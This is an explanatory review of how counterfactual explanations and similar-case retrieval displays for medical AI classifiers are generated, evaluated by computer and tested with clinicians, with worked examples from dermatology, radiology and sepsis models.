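# Counterfactual explanations and similar-case displays for clinicians who use AI

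## What counterfactual explanations and similar-case displays are, and how they are tested

Counterfactual explanations and similar-case displays are information that software can show beside a medical AI model's answer. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data or image, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different answer. A similar-case display is a set of earlier cases that resemble the present one, shown with their diagnoses. Researchers have proposed both to help clinicians decide whether to accept the model's answer. Studies can test whether clinicians like such an aid, whether they diagnose better with it, and whether it helps them catch the model's mistakes, but a result on one of these questions often leaves the others open.

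### One lesion, two aids

A dermatologist photographs a dark, slightly uneven spot on a patient's back, and a program returns "melanoma, 70%". The program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, here melanoma or naevus (an ordinary mole). Its developers adjusted it until its outputs matched the labels on thousands of photographs, the training data. The 70% is a confidence score. Unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes, there is no guarantee that seven in ten lesions with that score are melanomas.

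A dermatologist can't tell from the output "melanoma, 70%" what in the photograph produced it, and the cause can be irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified network whose melanoma scores rose when there were surgical pen marks on the skin. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it labelled harmless, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

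Developers usually explain an image model's output with a heat map, an overlay marking the regions that most influenced it. The map shows where those regions are, but the viewer has to infer why they mattered. If it highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist will look there, find something suspicious and assume that the model used it. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that she cannot know this, especially when a ruler or a pen mark lies in the same region. Heat maps are even harder to interpret on skin images because signs such as "multiple colors of pigment" overlap or spread across the whole picture, as DeGrave, Cai and colleagues observe in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

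A counterfactual explanation would put a second photograph next to the first, showing nearly the same lesion but with features that lead the classifier to label it "naevus". In an example from DeGrave and colleagues, the benign version of a lesion that a model had labelled malignant had lighter, more uniform pigmentation and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. The change in pigmentation is reassuring about the model because dermatologists also read darker pigmentation as a warning sign. The change in brown spots is less reassuring because they lie outside the lesion.

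If *f* is the classifier and *x* the original image, a counterfactual is an image *x′* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and a small distance between *x* and *x′*. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that changes the classification is strictly a counterfactual, and its closeness to the original determines how good the explanation is. A counterfactual is called valid if it changes the classifier's output. In medicine it should also be plausible, meaning that it looks like a case that could occur in a real patient.

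Counterfactuals can also explain models whose input is not an image. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew used a model that scores stroke patients' arm movements and presented the counterfactuals as sentences. According to one, the shoulder and elbow joint-angle measurements would have to drop to 0.65 and 0.19 for the score to fall from 2 (full range of motion) to 0 (limited). This describes how the model scores movement and does not predict what would happen to the patient if a therapist changed those angles.

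A similar-case display shows the original photograph unchanged alongside others, perhaps six earlier lesions, each with its diagnosis. The software finds them by converting every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have embeddings that are close together. This is a form of content-based image retrieval (CBIR), which searches an archive by what the images look like instead of by keywords. According to *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer-aided diagnosis, and radiomics*, retrieval gives a set of cases rather than the single response typical of a classifier.

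What a clinician can learn from similar cases depends on which cases the software may show. Unrestricted retrieval returns the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis, so the dermatologist might see four melanomas and two naevi, and the two naevi would give her reason to doubt a prediction of melanoma. Label-restricted retrieval returns only cases with the diagnosis the model has predicted, so all six would be melanomas even if the model were wrong. The count would then be no evidence that the prediction is right, and she could learn something only by judging how well the six cases match her patient's lesion.

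Some systems combine features of both aids. The method in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) presents artificial images that support the classifier's diagnosis and others that contrast with it. On screen, artificial exemplars resemble a similar-case display, but they don't show real patients and have no confirmed diagnoses.

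### Why either aid might help

The argument for counterfactuals starts from how people ask for explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work in philosophy and cognitive science and concluded that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur, so the question is always "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. A counterfactual answers this question, but only for one particular Q. If a dermatologist is wondering why a lesion is a melanoma rather than a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, warty growth), an image that turns it into a naevus does not answer the question.

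The argument for showing similar cases comes from studies of diagnosis. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) ran three experiments in which medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. The doctors did better when they had previously seen a similar case in the same setting. A similar case also helped more than a dissimilar one with the same diagnosis, so being reminded that the disease exists could not explain the whole benefit. The effect lasted at least two weeks and did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued through the alternatives. Norman and Brooks later estimated that about 30% of dermatological diagnosis rests on resemblance to a specific earlier case.

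That is decent evidence that doctors use remembered cases, but weaker evidence for showing them unfamiliar cases picked by software, whose measure of similarity may differ from theirs. People's sense of similarity can also change with training. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) gave medically naive students 500 training trials on ten kinds of skin lesion, and the training changed how alike the lesions looked to them. Images that look alike to a specialist may therefore look unrelated to a beginner. *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser* reports a related view from radiology, that people who trained by reading thousands of images may get more from reference images than from a probability.

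Proponents of both aids also claim that their aid makes the clinician think. Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to do this because the user has to work out what would change the output. They thought feature-based and example-based explanations mostly supply material for confirming the answer. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, make nearly the opposite case for examples. They showed physicians four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as having the predicted diagnosis. They argued that the physician must compare these with the present film before accepting the answer, which is a form of verification. These positions cannot both be right in general, and deciding between them requires empirical tests.

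People may also skip the thinking when it takes too much effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this view. Explanations reduced uncritical agreement when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more often when good performance paid better. If so, an aid that requires active comparison could fail because of the effort involved, at least in a busy clinic. All of these reasons are hypotheses about what clinicians will do, and they need to be tested in experiments.

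### The comparisons a test needs

In a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed about 66% of lesions correctly by themselves and about 73% when a program showed them its diagnosis with an explanation. The explanation accounted for very little of this improvement.

In one study, clinicians separated melanomas from naevi first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation listed recognised skin features and marked where they were, so it was neither a counterfactual nor a set of similar cases. Mean balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on melanomas and on naevi, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. Chance could easily produce the gain of about one point from adding the explanation (P = 0.34).

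The arithmetic is general. Call the accuracies in the three conditions A, B and C. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

and only the last bracket belongs to the aid. A study that compares the first condition with the third measures the whole sum, and a good classifier will make almost any decoration on the screen look useful.

A study that leaves out the first condition, in which clinicians work unaided, cannot show whether they needed the model. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study with no unaided condition, found that dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis and 82.7% with the explanation added, a significant gain of 2.8 points. This is the right comparison for measuring the explanation's effect, but the dermatologists saw the same images again in the second phase, which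 may also have helped them. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians first read breast ultrasound images alone and then received progressively more explanation in a fixed order, so the results mix the effects of practice and fatigue with the effect of the explanations.

Random assignment to conditions avoids that problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) used it to compare clinicians alone, clinicians with all of a model's predictions, and clinicians with a version that withheld potentially harmful ones. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. A fourth condition with a heat map is also useful because it compares the new aid with the one developers would otherwise use. Two conditions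 are enough when clinicians search for similar cases without seeing a model's diagnosis, because the study doesn't need to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the similar cases.

Even a study with the right conditions can mislead if its analysis pools all the cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked laypeople to tell melanomas from naevi. Every participant saw ten images on which the model was right and two on which it was wrong. In the group that saw only the model's answer and its confidence, accuracy rose by 4.8 points overall, but it rose by 8.6 points where the model was right and fell by 14.6 where it was wrong. The average was positive because right answers outnumbered wrong ones five to one. If both effects stayed the same size, a model that was right less than about 63% of the time would have lowered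 these people's accuracy overall.

Splitting results by whether the model was correct also requires an unaided condition, because the cases a model gets wrong may be hard for everyone. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, physicians without AI correctly diagnosed 45% of the X-rays the model got right and 24% of those it got wrong. Physicians who saw the model's diagnosis scored 64% and 27%. The second group of images was harder even without AI, so the drop from 64% to 27% does not by itself show that physicians followed the model blindly. Accuracy alone cannot rule that out either, since a physician may have replaced her own error with the model's.

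### What the studies measure

Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A clinician who ignores the model's advice never over-relies on it, and an aid that made all clinicians suspicious of every answer would reduce over-reliance but also lead them to reject good advice.

The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often the clinician's diagnosis matches the model's wrong one. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, that share was 63% when clinicians saw only the model's diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The 95% interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +10.9 points, so the explanation may have had no effect or done a fair amount of harm. Because wrong answers are usually a small part of a test set, the estimates that matter most for safety tend to be the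 least precise.

Agreement with a model's wrong answers also overstates reliance, since some clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can avoid this by recording each clinician's diagnosis first, then showing the model's answer and counting who switches, but this changes the behaviour under study. Xu and colleagues tried both orders and found that people did worse on cases the model got wrong when they saw its answer before deciding. An experiment that asks for the human diagnosis first may therefore find less over-reliance than occurs in a clinic where the answer is already on the screen.

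*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures reliance, a behaviour, by counting how often participants used a system's predictions. It measures trust, an attitude, by asking how willing they were to rely on the system. The two can diverge among clinicians. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who express scepticism about AI advice but still use it. More trust is also not always better. Lee and Chew's participants gave the system a trust score of 73.78 out of 100 when it highlighted important features and 45.20 when it showed counterfactuals. The system was right on three of eight outputs, so the lower score better matched its accuracy.

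A clinician's confidence in her diagnosis has the same weakness. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, confidence rose by about 12% with the explanations, while accuracy hardly changed. Clinicians' stated preferences affect whether they will use a display, but are weak evidence that it improves their diagnoses. Time matters because studying six photographs takes longer than reading a number, and an aid that improves accuracy in an unhurried experiment may go unused in a twelve-minute appointment.

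### Kinds of study

Tests run by computer, without clinicians, check whether a counterfactual flips the model's output or how often retrieved cases have the right diagnosis. An aid that fails these tests is probably not worth testing with clinicians, but passing them does not mean it is helpful. Some teams then test the same system with clinicians. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reports retrieval accuracy and a subsequent reader study at the University Hospital Zurich.

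In an expert audit, specialists use the explanations to investigate the model itself. DeGrave and colleagues discovered a dependence on background skin texture by having two dermatologists annotate thousands of counterfactual images from five skin classifiers. An audit can expose a fault before the model is used on patients, but it cannot show whether a doctor with one counterfactual and a patient waiting would notice that fault. The audit's images may also mislead if they change several features at once.

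Experiments on judgement, with clinicians or laypeople, can isolate cause and effect. Laypeople are easier to recruit in large numbers, but their results may not apply to doctors. Orson Xu, the lead author of the dermatology experiments, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Some experiments use a simulated model, which lets researchers control its errors. Real models make stranger mistakes, and real explanations of those mistakes may be less tidy than invented ones.

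A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without an aid, and researchers score every answer against a reference diagnosis. The setting is artificial, however. Solomon and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which the model was right only two-thirds of the time, and their physicians saw static images on a website, had no patients to examine, and could not harm anyone with a wrong answer.

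Interviews and observation can reveal needs that an experimenter would not have thought to test. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how it worked, but a clinician who saw a risk score of 1% just after examining a child wanted to compare her judgement with the system's. The team built a timeline showing the prediction for each five-second window, so that she could go to the flagged moments and judge them herself. A study like this can show why clinicians want an aid, but not how many diagnoses the aid would improve.

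Studies of hospital use test the aid amid interruptions, time pressure and real consequences. Researchers have much less control there, because the true diagnosis may arrive months later or never, and clinicians choose when to open the aid. Systematic reviews can collect all these kinds of evidence, but the studies they cover use terms loosely. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found multiple definitions of the qualities that researchers set out to measure, so two studies that both report a rise in "trust" may have asked their clinicians different things.

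## How counterfactual explanations are produced and checked by computer

To produce a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and looks for the smallest change to the patient's data that alters the model's answer. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as small. With images, the program must also keep the result recognisable as a picture of a patient.

### The search, on a model with two inputs

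Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as one expression:

min over *x′*, max over λ:  λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

As before, *f* is the model, *x* is the patient's actual data and *x′* is the altered version. The target *y′* is the output the user asks about, such as a risk of 50%. The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the output equals the target. The distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The weight λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance. In practice, the program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to *y′*.

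Take an invented model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

log-odds = −6 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.04 × heart rate

Blood lactate tends to rise when organs get too little oxygen. The risk is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 has log-odds of −6 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.04 × 110 = 1.6, which is a risk of 83%. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so a counterfactual that reaches 50% has to lower the log-odds by 1.6. Lowering lactate to 2.0 would do this (0.8 × 2 = 1.6), as would lowering the heart rate to 70 (0.04 × 40 = 1.6) or many combinations of smaller reductions in both.

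To find which of these is nearest, the program needs a way to compare two units of lactate with 40 heartbeats. Suppose it divides each change by the typical spread among patients, which is 1 for lactate and 15 for heart rate. Changing lactate alone then gives a distance of 2.0, and changing heart rate alone gives 40/15, or 2.67. By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the nearest point changes both, to a lactate of 2.72 and a heart rate of 95.6, at a distance of √(1.28² + 0.96²) = 1.6. Manhattan distance adds the changes together, so the same point is 1.28 + 0.96 = 2.24 away, and changing lactate alone gives a nearer point.

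Wachter and colleagues recommended Manhattan distance because it tends to leave most variables unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read. They divided each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between one person's value and the median. The nearest counterfactual therefore depends on whose records set the scale. If heart rates in a hospital's records were spread twice as widely, with a median absolute deviation of 30 instead of 15, the scaled heart-rate change would be only 1.33. The nearest counterfactual would become a heart rate of 70 with lactate unchanged, so the explanation would point to a different variable even though the model and the patient were the same.

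Wachter and colleagues used real data to generate counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the counterfactual gave this student a grade average of 8.4, far beyond any real one. With the scaled Manhattan distance, the average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The search also gave fractional and negative values to race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, until the researchers restricted it to those two values. A medical program would need the same restriction for variables such as whether a patient has had a stroke.

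### Changing the output without treating the patient

According to the sepsis model, this patient's risk would be 50% if her heart rate were 70. A doctor could slow her heart with a beta-blocker, and the model's output would fall, but she would still have the infection. Her fast heartbeat may even have been helping to keep blood flowing to her organs, in which case the drug would make her worse. In a model fitted to patient records, the heart-rate coefficient of 0.04 would reflect how often sepsis occurred with a fast heart rate, which is not evidence about what slowing the heart would do. Finding the causal effect requires a trial, or at least a defensible account of which variables affect which others.

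The counterfactual also changes one measurement while holding the other constant. Successful treatment of the infection would probably lower both, so a patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 70 may be unusual. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats variables as independent. They thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and to explain to laypeople, but said such models might help medical professionals choose an intervention. In one of their examples, a network that scored diabetes risk produced the statement that a woman would have a score of 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. The statement describes only the network's behavior, but a reader could easily mistake it for medical advice.

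Much of the confusion probably comes from the setting in which people first used these explanations.

 

Lowering a patient's score does not make her less ill, because her illness does not depend on the model's output. In lending, the model's output is the decision itself, so an applicant who raises her income to the stated figure changes the decision.

### Why images need something more

An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels contains 262,144 pixel values. The smallest change that flips a classifier's output is usually a faint scatter of altered pixels that nobody can see. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example, and it satisfies the expression above without explaining the classifier's decision. Wachter and colleagues noted that such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and they wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images. Most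 later methods add a generator, a second model trained to produce medical images, and search only among the images it can produce.

**Latent Shift.** Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used a simple generator, an autoencoder, on chest X-rays. Its encoder *E* compresses an X-ray into an embedding *z* = *E*(*x*), and its decoder *D* rebuilds the X-ray from *z*. The program works out in which direction a small change to *z* would raise the classifier's output fastest, moves *z* along that direction and decodes the result:

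*z*_λ = *z* + λ · ∂*f*(*D*(*z*))/∂*z*,  *x′*_λ = *D*(*z*_λ)

In this method, λ is the length of the step, and a negative value lowers the classifier's output. A series of steps produces the frames of a short video in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks and grows. The researchers chose the range of λ so that the prediction fell by 30% and rose by 5%. A 30% fall may not cross the classifier's threshold, so a video can end before the classification changes.

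The autoencoder and the classifier are trained separately, which lets the method work with existing classifiers. It also means the decoder can show only what the embedding has kept. When Cohen and colleagues used a large embedding, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. A smaller embedding gave control over heart size, but one that was too small lost the ribs. If a classifier relied on a detail as fine as a rib fracture, the resulting video could omit it.

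**GAN translation.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other, which improves both. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained one generator to turn normal chest X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia and another to do the reverse. They had no paired X-rays of the same patient with and without pneumonia, so they trained the generators to make an image translated to the other class and back match the original.

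Trained this way, the generators learn how the two labelled groups differ, which may not be what the classifier uses. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any translated image that the classifier did not assign to the opposite class. The share of test images that changed class rose from 37.75% to 94.68%. With the penalty, the class changed for 99.77% of images of normal lungs and 87.19% of images labelled as showing pneumonia.

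A translated image shows all its changes at once, and may include more than the classifier needed to change its prediction. The researchers trained the GAN to produce images that the classifier would assign to the opposite class with complete certainty, because they wanted changes that non-experts could see. The discriminator also rewards anything that makes the image look typical of its new class, including features that the classifier ignores. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* tested this method on brain scans and skin lesions and found that the counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did, apparently because the GAN had learned a single transformation and applied it to every image.

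**StyleGAN attributes.** *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which tries to show the changes one at a time. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN with internal settings that often control single visible attributes. The generator is trained to rebuild each image so that the classifier's output stays about the same as for the original. Without this requirement, a generator trained on retinal photographs might never learn to draw the signs of a particular disease. The program then turns each setting up and down on many images and keeps the one that changes the classifier's output most. It sets aside the images explained by that setting and repeats the search on the rest. For an individual patient, it can display the strongest attributes separately or combine them until the classification flips.

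In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. Some of the attributes it found were familiar medical signs, such as an enlarged heart. Others were not medical. Underexposure in X-rays was associated with predictions of abnormality, and eye make-up with predictions of low haemoglobin. Showing attributes separately helps because a more striking change in the same picture could hide the make-up. Experts still have to interpret each attribute, and the researchers describe the method as "not designed to infer causality".

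The separation is not always complete. *TACE* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ. If an organ's outline changes together with a lesion inside it, the viewer can't tell which change altered the classifier's output.

**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, used one to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Their program adds noise to the patient's photograph and then removes it step by step. At each step, the diffusion model makes the image look more like a real retina, the classifier moves it towards the target diagnosis, and a distance penalty keeps it close to the original.

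Guidance from an ordinary classifier was often too weak to produce visible lesions, so the researchers added a second classifier, trained to resist tiny pixel changes. It produced much clearer lesions but had a lower balanced accuracy (74.35%, against 80.67% for the ordinary one). The researchers kept the direction of its guidance within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's. This improved the pictures, but the lesions in them depend partly on a classifier other than the one being explained.

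Specialists who tried to pick the generated photograph out of three were right only 36.3% of the time, barely above chance, but the method omitted some signs of disease. It drew only a few scattered haemorrhages when the target was the most advanced disease, and it never produced bleeding into the gel of the eye. In cross-sectional scans, it filled in abnormal cavities but did not restore the retina's normal thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the generator was trained on too few advanced cases, or that the classifiers did not use the missing signs. The images look the same in either case, so someone trying to understand the classifier cannot determine from them whether it uses those signs.

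### A method without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* makes that ambiguity its main argument, since a generator explains one opaque model with another. Its alternative starts from images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased. A program covers parts of each image and checks the classifier's output to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label. "Causal" here refers to what causes the classifier's output, not to what causes the disease.

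The program starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy, finds the most similar diseased scan, and takes the brightness values of its decisive pixels. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values until the classifier labels the scan diseased. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. At the distance limits that the researchers highlight, the better version of the method succeeded on 85% of brain scans and 67% of skin images. On the skin images, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often than this method only when the limits allowed larger changes.

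Even without the generator, the result still depends on the archive of diseased images and on the position of the rectangle, which by default is where the abnormality was in the other patient. The program borrows brightness values but not the shape of a tumour, so the altered patch may not look like any tumour a radiologist has seen. The researchers accept this because a classifier that reports a tumour when given a meaningless patch has the kind of fault an audit should find. It is less clear what a doctor should do with such a patch when deciding about a patient, and the researchers leave it to future work to establish whether clinicians find the images useful.

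### Scores that pull against each other

Researchers usually score counterfactuals for validity, closeness to the original, the number of features changed, plausibility and sometimes diversity, meaning how much several counterfactuals for the same patient differ. Improving one score often makes another worse. Ilanchezian and colleagues measured the conflict between validity and closeness by varying their distance penalty:

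| Strength of distance penalty | Healthy to diseased: share that flipped | Diseased to healthy: share that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94% |

A weaker penalty flipped the AI's prediction for more images, but at 0.2 it also visibly altered the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5, partly by looking at the images.

Being close and changing few features can also conflict. In the sepsis example, the nearest point by straight-line distance changes both measurements, while a slightly more distant one changes only lactate. Plausibility conflicts with both goals, because the surest way to get a plausible counterfactual is to use a real patient from the other class, and two real patients differ in many ways at once. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) built counterfactual heart tracings from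 real patients' recordings and still had to change 78% of the signal. Overall validity was 81.3%, but it ranged by diagnosis from 98.9% for heart attack to 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A cardiologist asking about hypertrophy would mostly get tracings that failed to change the model's answer.

Comparisons between methods need similar care. Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, tested five methods on 60 cases. Their own method looks for combinations of features that occurred together in real patients, then undoes every change that isn't needed to alter the classifier's prediction. It changed an average of 2.37 of the classifier's 62 features, while a version of Wachter's method changed nearly all of them, 61.62 on average.

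This figure is a poor guide to how Wachter's method performs in general. The classifier was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which lacks the smooth gradients that the original search follows. The version tested also used squared distance, which spreads changes across variables, instead of the scaled Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues chose to prevent this. Isa and colleagues say that the figure does not fairly represent the method on models with gradients. Much of their method's advantage came from undoing unnecessary changes (without that step it changed 5.05 features), and there is no obvious reason why other methods could not add the same step.

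The labels are also a problem. All the patients in the data had breast cancer, and "malignant" meant high-risk according to stage, lymph nodes, spread or receptor status. The paper lists these variables among the model's inputs, so a counterfactual that changes two of them may do little more than repeat the rule that defined the label. The study did not measure plausibility numerically, and no clinicians took part.

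In the same comparison, DiCE, a method that aims for diverse counterfactuals, scored 0.917 for closeness, better than the 0.900 of the method that Isa and colleagues proposed. But only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the classification. The rest stayed close to the original largely because they changed so little, so a closeness score is of little use unless it excludes these failures.

It is useful to generate several different counterfactuals because one shows only some of what a model depends on. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depends on race, but if race stays the same, the decision may still depend on it. Similarly, a melanoma counterfactual that leaves a pen mark in place does not prove that the classifier ignores pen marks. Starting the search from several random points can produce different counterfactuals,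 but these may be further from the patient's data, and the clinician has more to read.

### What computer scores cannot establish

Explanations that score better may not look better. Cohen and colleagues measured how much the regions changed by Latent Shift overlapped with the regions experts had marked as diseased. Larger embeddings gave more overlap but worse videos, with jerky changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. They concluded that the overlap score itself was questionable.

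Closeness also doesn't reliably predict which counterfactual people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers pairs of changes that would turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. The workers chose the closer option in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and the option with fewer changes in about 69%. The researchers had picked pairs on which plain closeness disagreed with a version weighted by their own estimates of difficulty, so the figure might differ for ordinary pairs. The workers were also judging what they would be willing to do to get a loan, while a clinician has other reasons to prefer one counterfactual, such as whether it concerns the diagnosis she is considering.

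None of the five scores uses the patient's true diagnosis. Suppose that the patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 is bleeding internally and has no infection. The sepsis model still gives her a risk of 83%, and the program still finds that a lactate of 2.0 would bring it down to 50%. Validity, closeness and the number of features changed are the same as they would be if she had sepsis. Only an experiment with doctors can show whether reading that explanation would lead them to suspect a bleed.

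## How similar cases are chosen and checked by computer

Unlike a counterfactual program, which has to make a new image, a similar-case program only has to choose among existing ones. Its display depends on who confirmed the diagnoses in the archive and on which cases have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them.

### The archive and the embedding

A clinician will probably read the diagnosis under a retrieved image as a fact. In *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) argue that each diagnosis should be based on tissue examination, genetic testing or another accepted standard, because otherwise even the closest visual match can mislead.

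*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive of this kind for MRI scans of the eye and its socket. Disease there is rare, and most radiologists have little experience with it. The scans came from hospitals in Berlin, Paris and La Jolla, California. The researchers included a case only if clinical or tissue findings had confirmed the diagnosis, the lesion was visible and treatment had not yet begun. Three expert radiologists drew a box around every lesion.

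To build the embedding, the team started with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. Such networks learn to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, which teaches them shapes and textures but not which diseases these indicate. The team trained DINOv2 further on public radiology images and then on their own scans.

The network divides an MRI slice into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch and one for the whole slice. A plain average over the patches would dilute the signal from a small lesion, so the team used generalised-mean pooling, which raises each value to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. If one patch in ten responds strongly to a lesion, with a value of 1.0, and the other nine have values of 0.1, the plain average is 0.19, but the pooled value with *p* = 3 is 0.47.

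In the last stage of training, the team used the ArcFace loss. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. ArcFace gives each class (here, each diagnosis) its own direction in the space of embeddings and measures the angle θ between an image's embedding and each of these directions:

*L* = −log [ e^(*s* cos(θ_own + *m*)) / ( e^(*s* cos(θ_own + *m*)) + Σ e^(*s* cos θ_other) ) ]

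θ_own is the angle to the correct diagnosis, the sum runs over all the other diagnoses, and *s* is a scaling factor. The margin *m* makes the task harder than ordinary classification. For example, an ordinary classifier would correctly classify an image that lies 50° from its own diagnosis and 60° from another. With a margin of 29°, the loss treats the 50° as 79°, so the image counts as closer to the other diagnosis, and training keeps moving it towards its own. As a result, cases with the same diagnosis form tight clusters, with gaps between the clusters.

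After this training, a short distance between two cases partly reflects the network's prediction that they share a diagnosis. This helps in finding relevant cases. But if a classifier learned from the same labels, the retrieved cases are not an independent check on it, because the network and the classifier may have learned the same mistakes.

An embedding can also be a short list of measurements. *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (Choe, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared CT scans of patients with obstructive lung disease by the extent of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), the size of the holes it leaves, the thickness of the airway walls and the number of small blood vessels near the lung surface. A doctor can check these measurements much more easily than the numbers in a learned embedding, but the search ignores any feature that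 isn't on the list.

### Searching five billion patches

Programs usually compare embeddings by Euclidean distance or by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If every embedding has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same ranking. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because cosine distance ignores length.

A computer can calculate one distance quickly, but calculating the distance to every item in a large archive takes too long. Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, tested a lung CT tool that searches 6,542 scans. A radiologist draws a rectangle around a suspicious area, and the tool looks for similar patches, or small pieces, of other scans. Its developers had cut the scans into more than five billion patches. To return results within a second,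 the tool uses an index that sorts the patches into groups in advance, so it can skip most of them during a search.

The tool has a separate index for each of 19 imaging patterns, with about 260 million patches in each if they were evenly spread. Suppose one index holds 256 million patches in 16,000 groups of 16,000. The program can compare the new patch with the centre of each group and then with the members of the nearest group, which takes 32,000 comparisons instead of 256 million. However, it can miss the closest patch if that patch lies just inside a neighbouring group.

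The tool first estimates which three patterns are most likely in the rectangle, then searches only the indexes for those three. If the true pattern is not among them, the tool cannot show any example of it, however similar.

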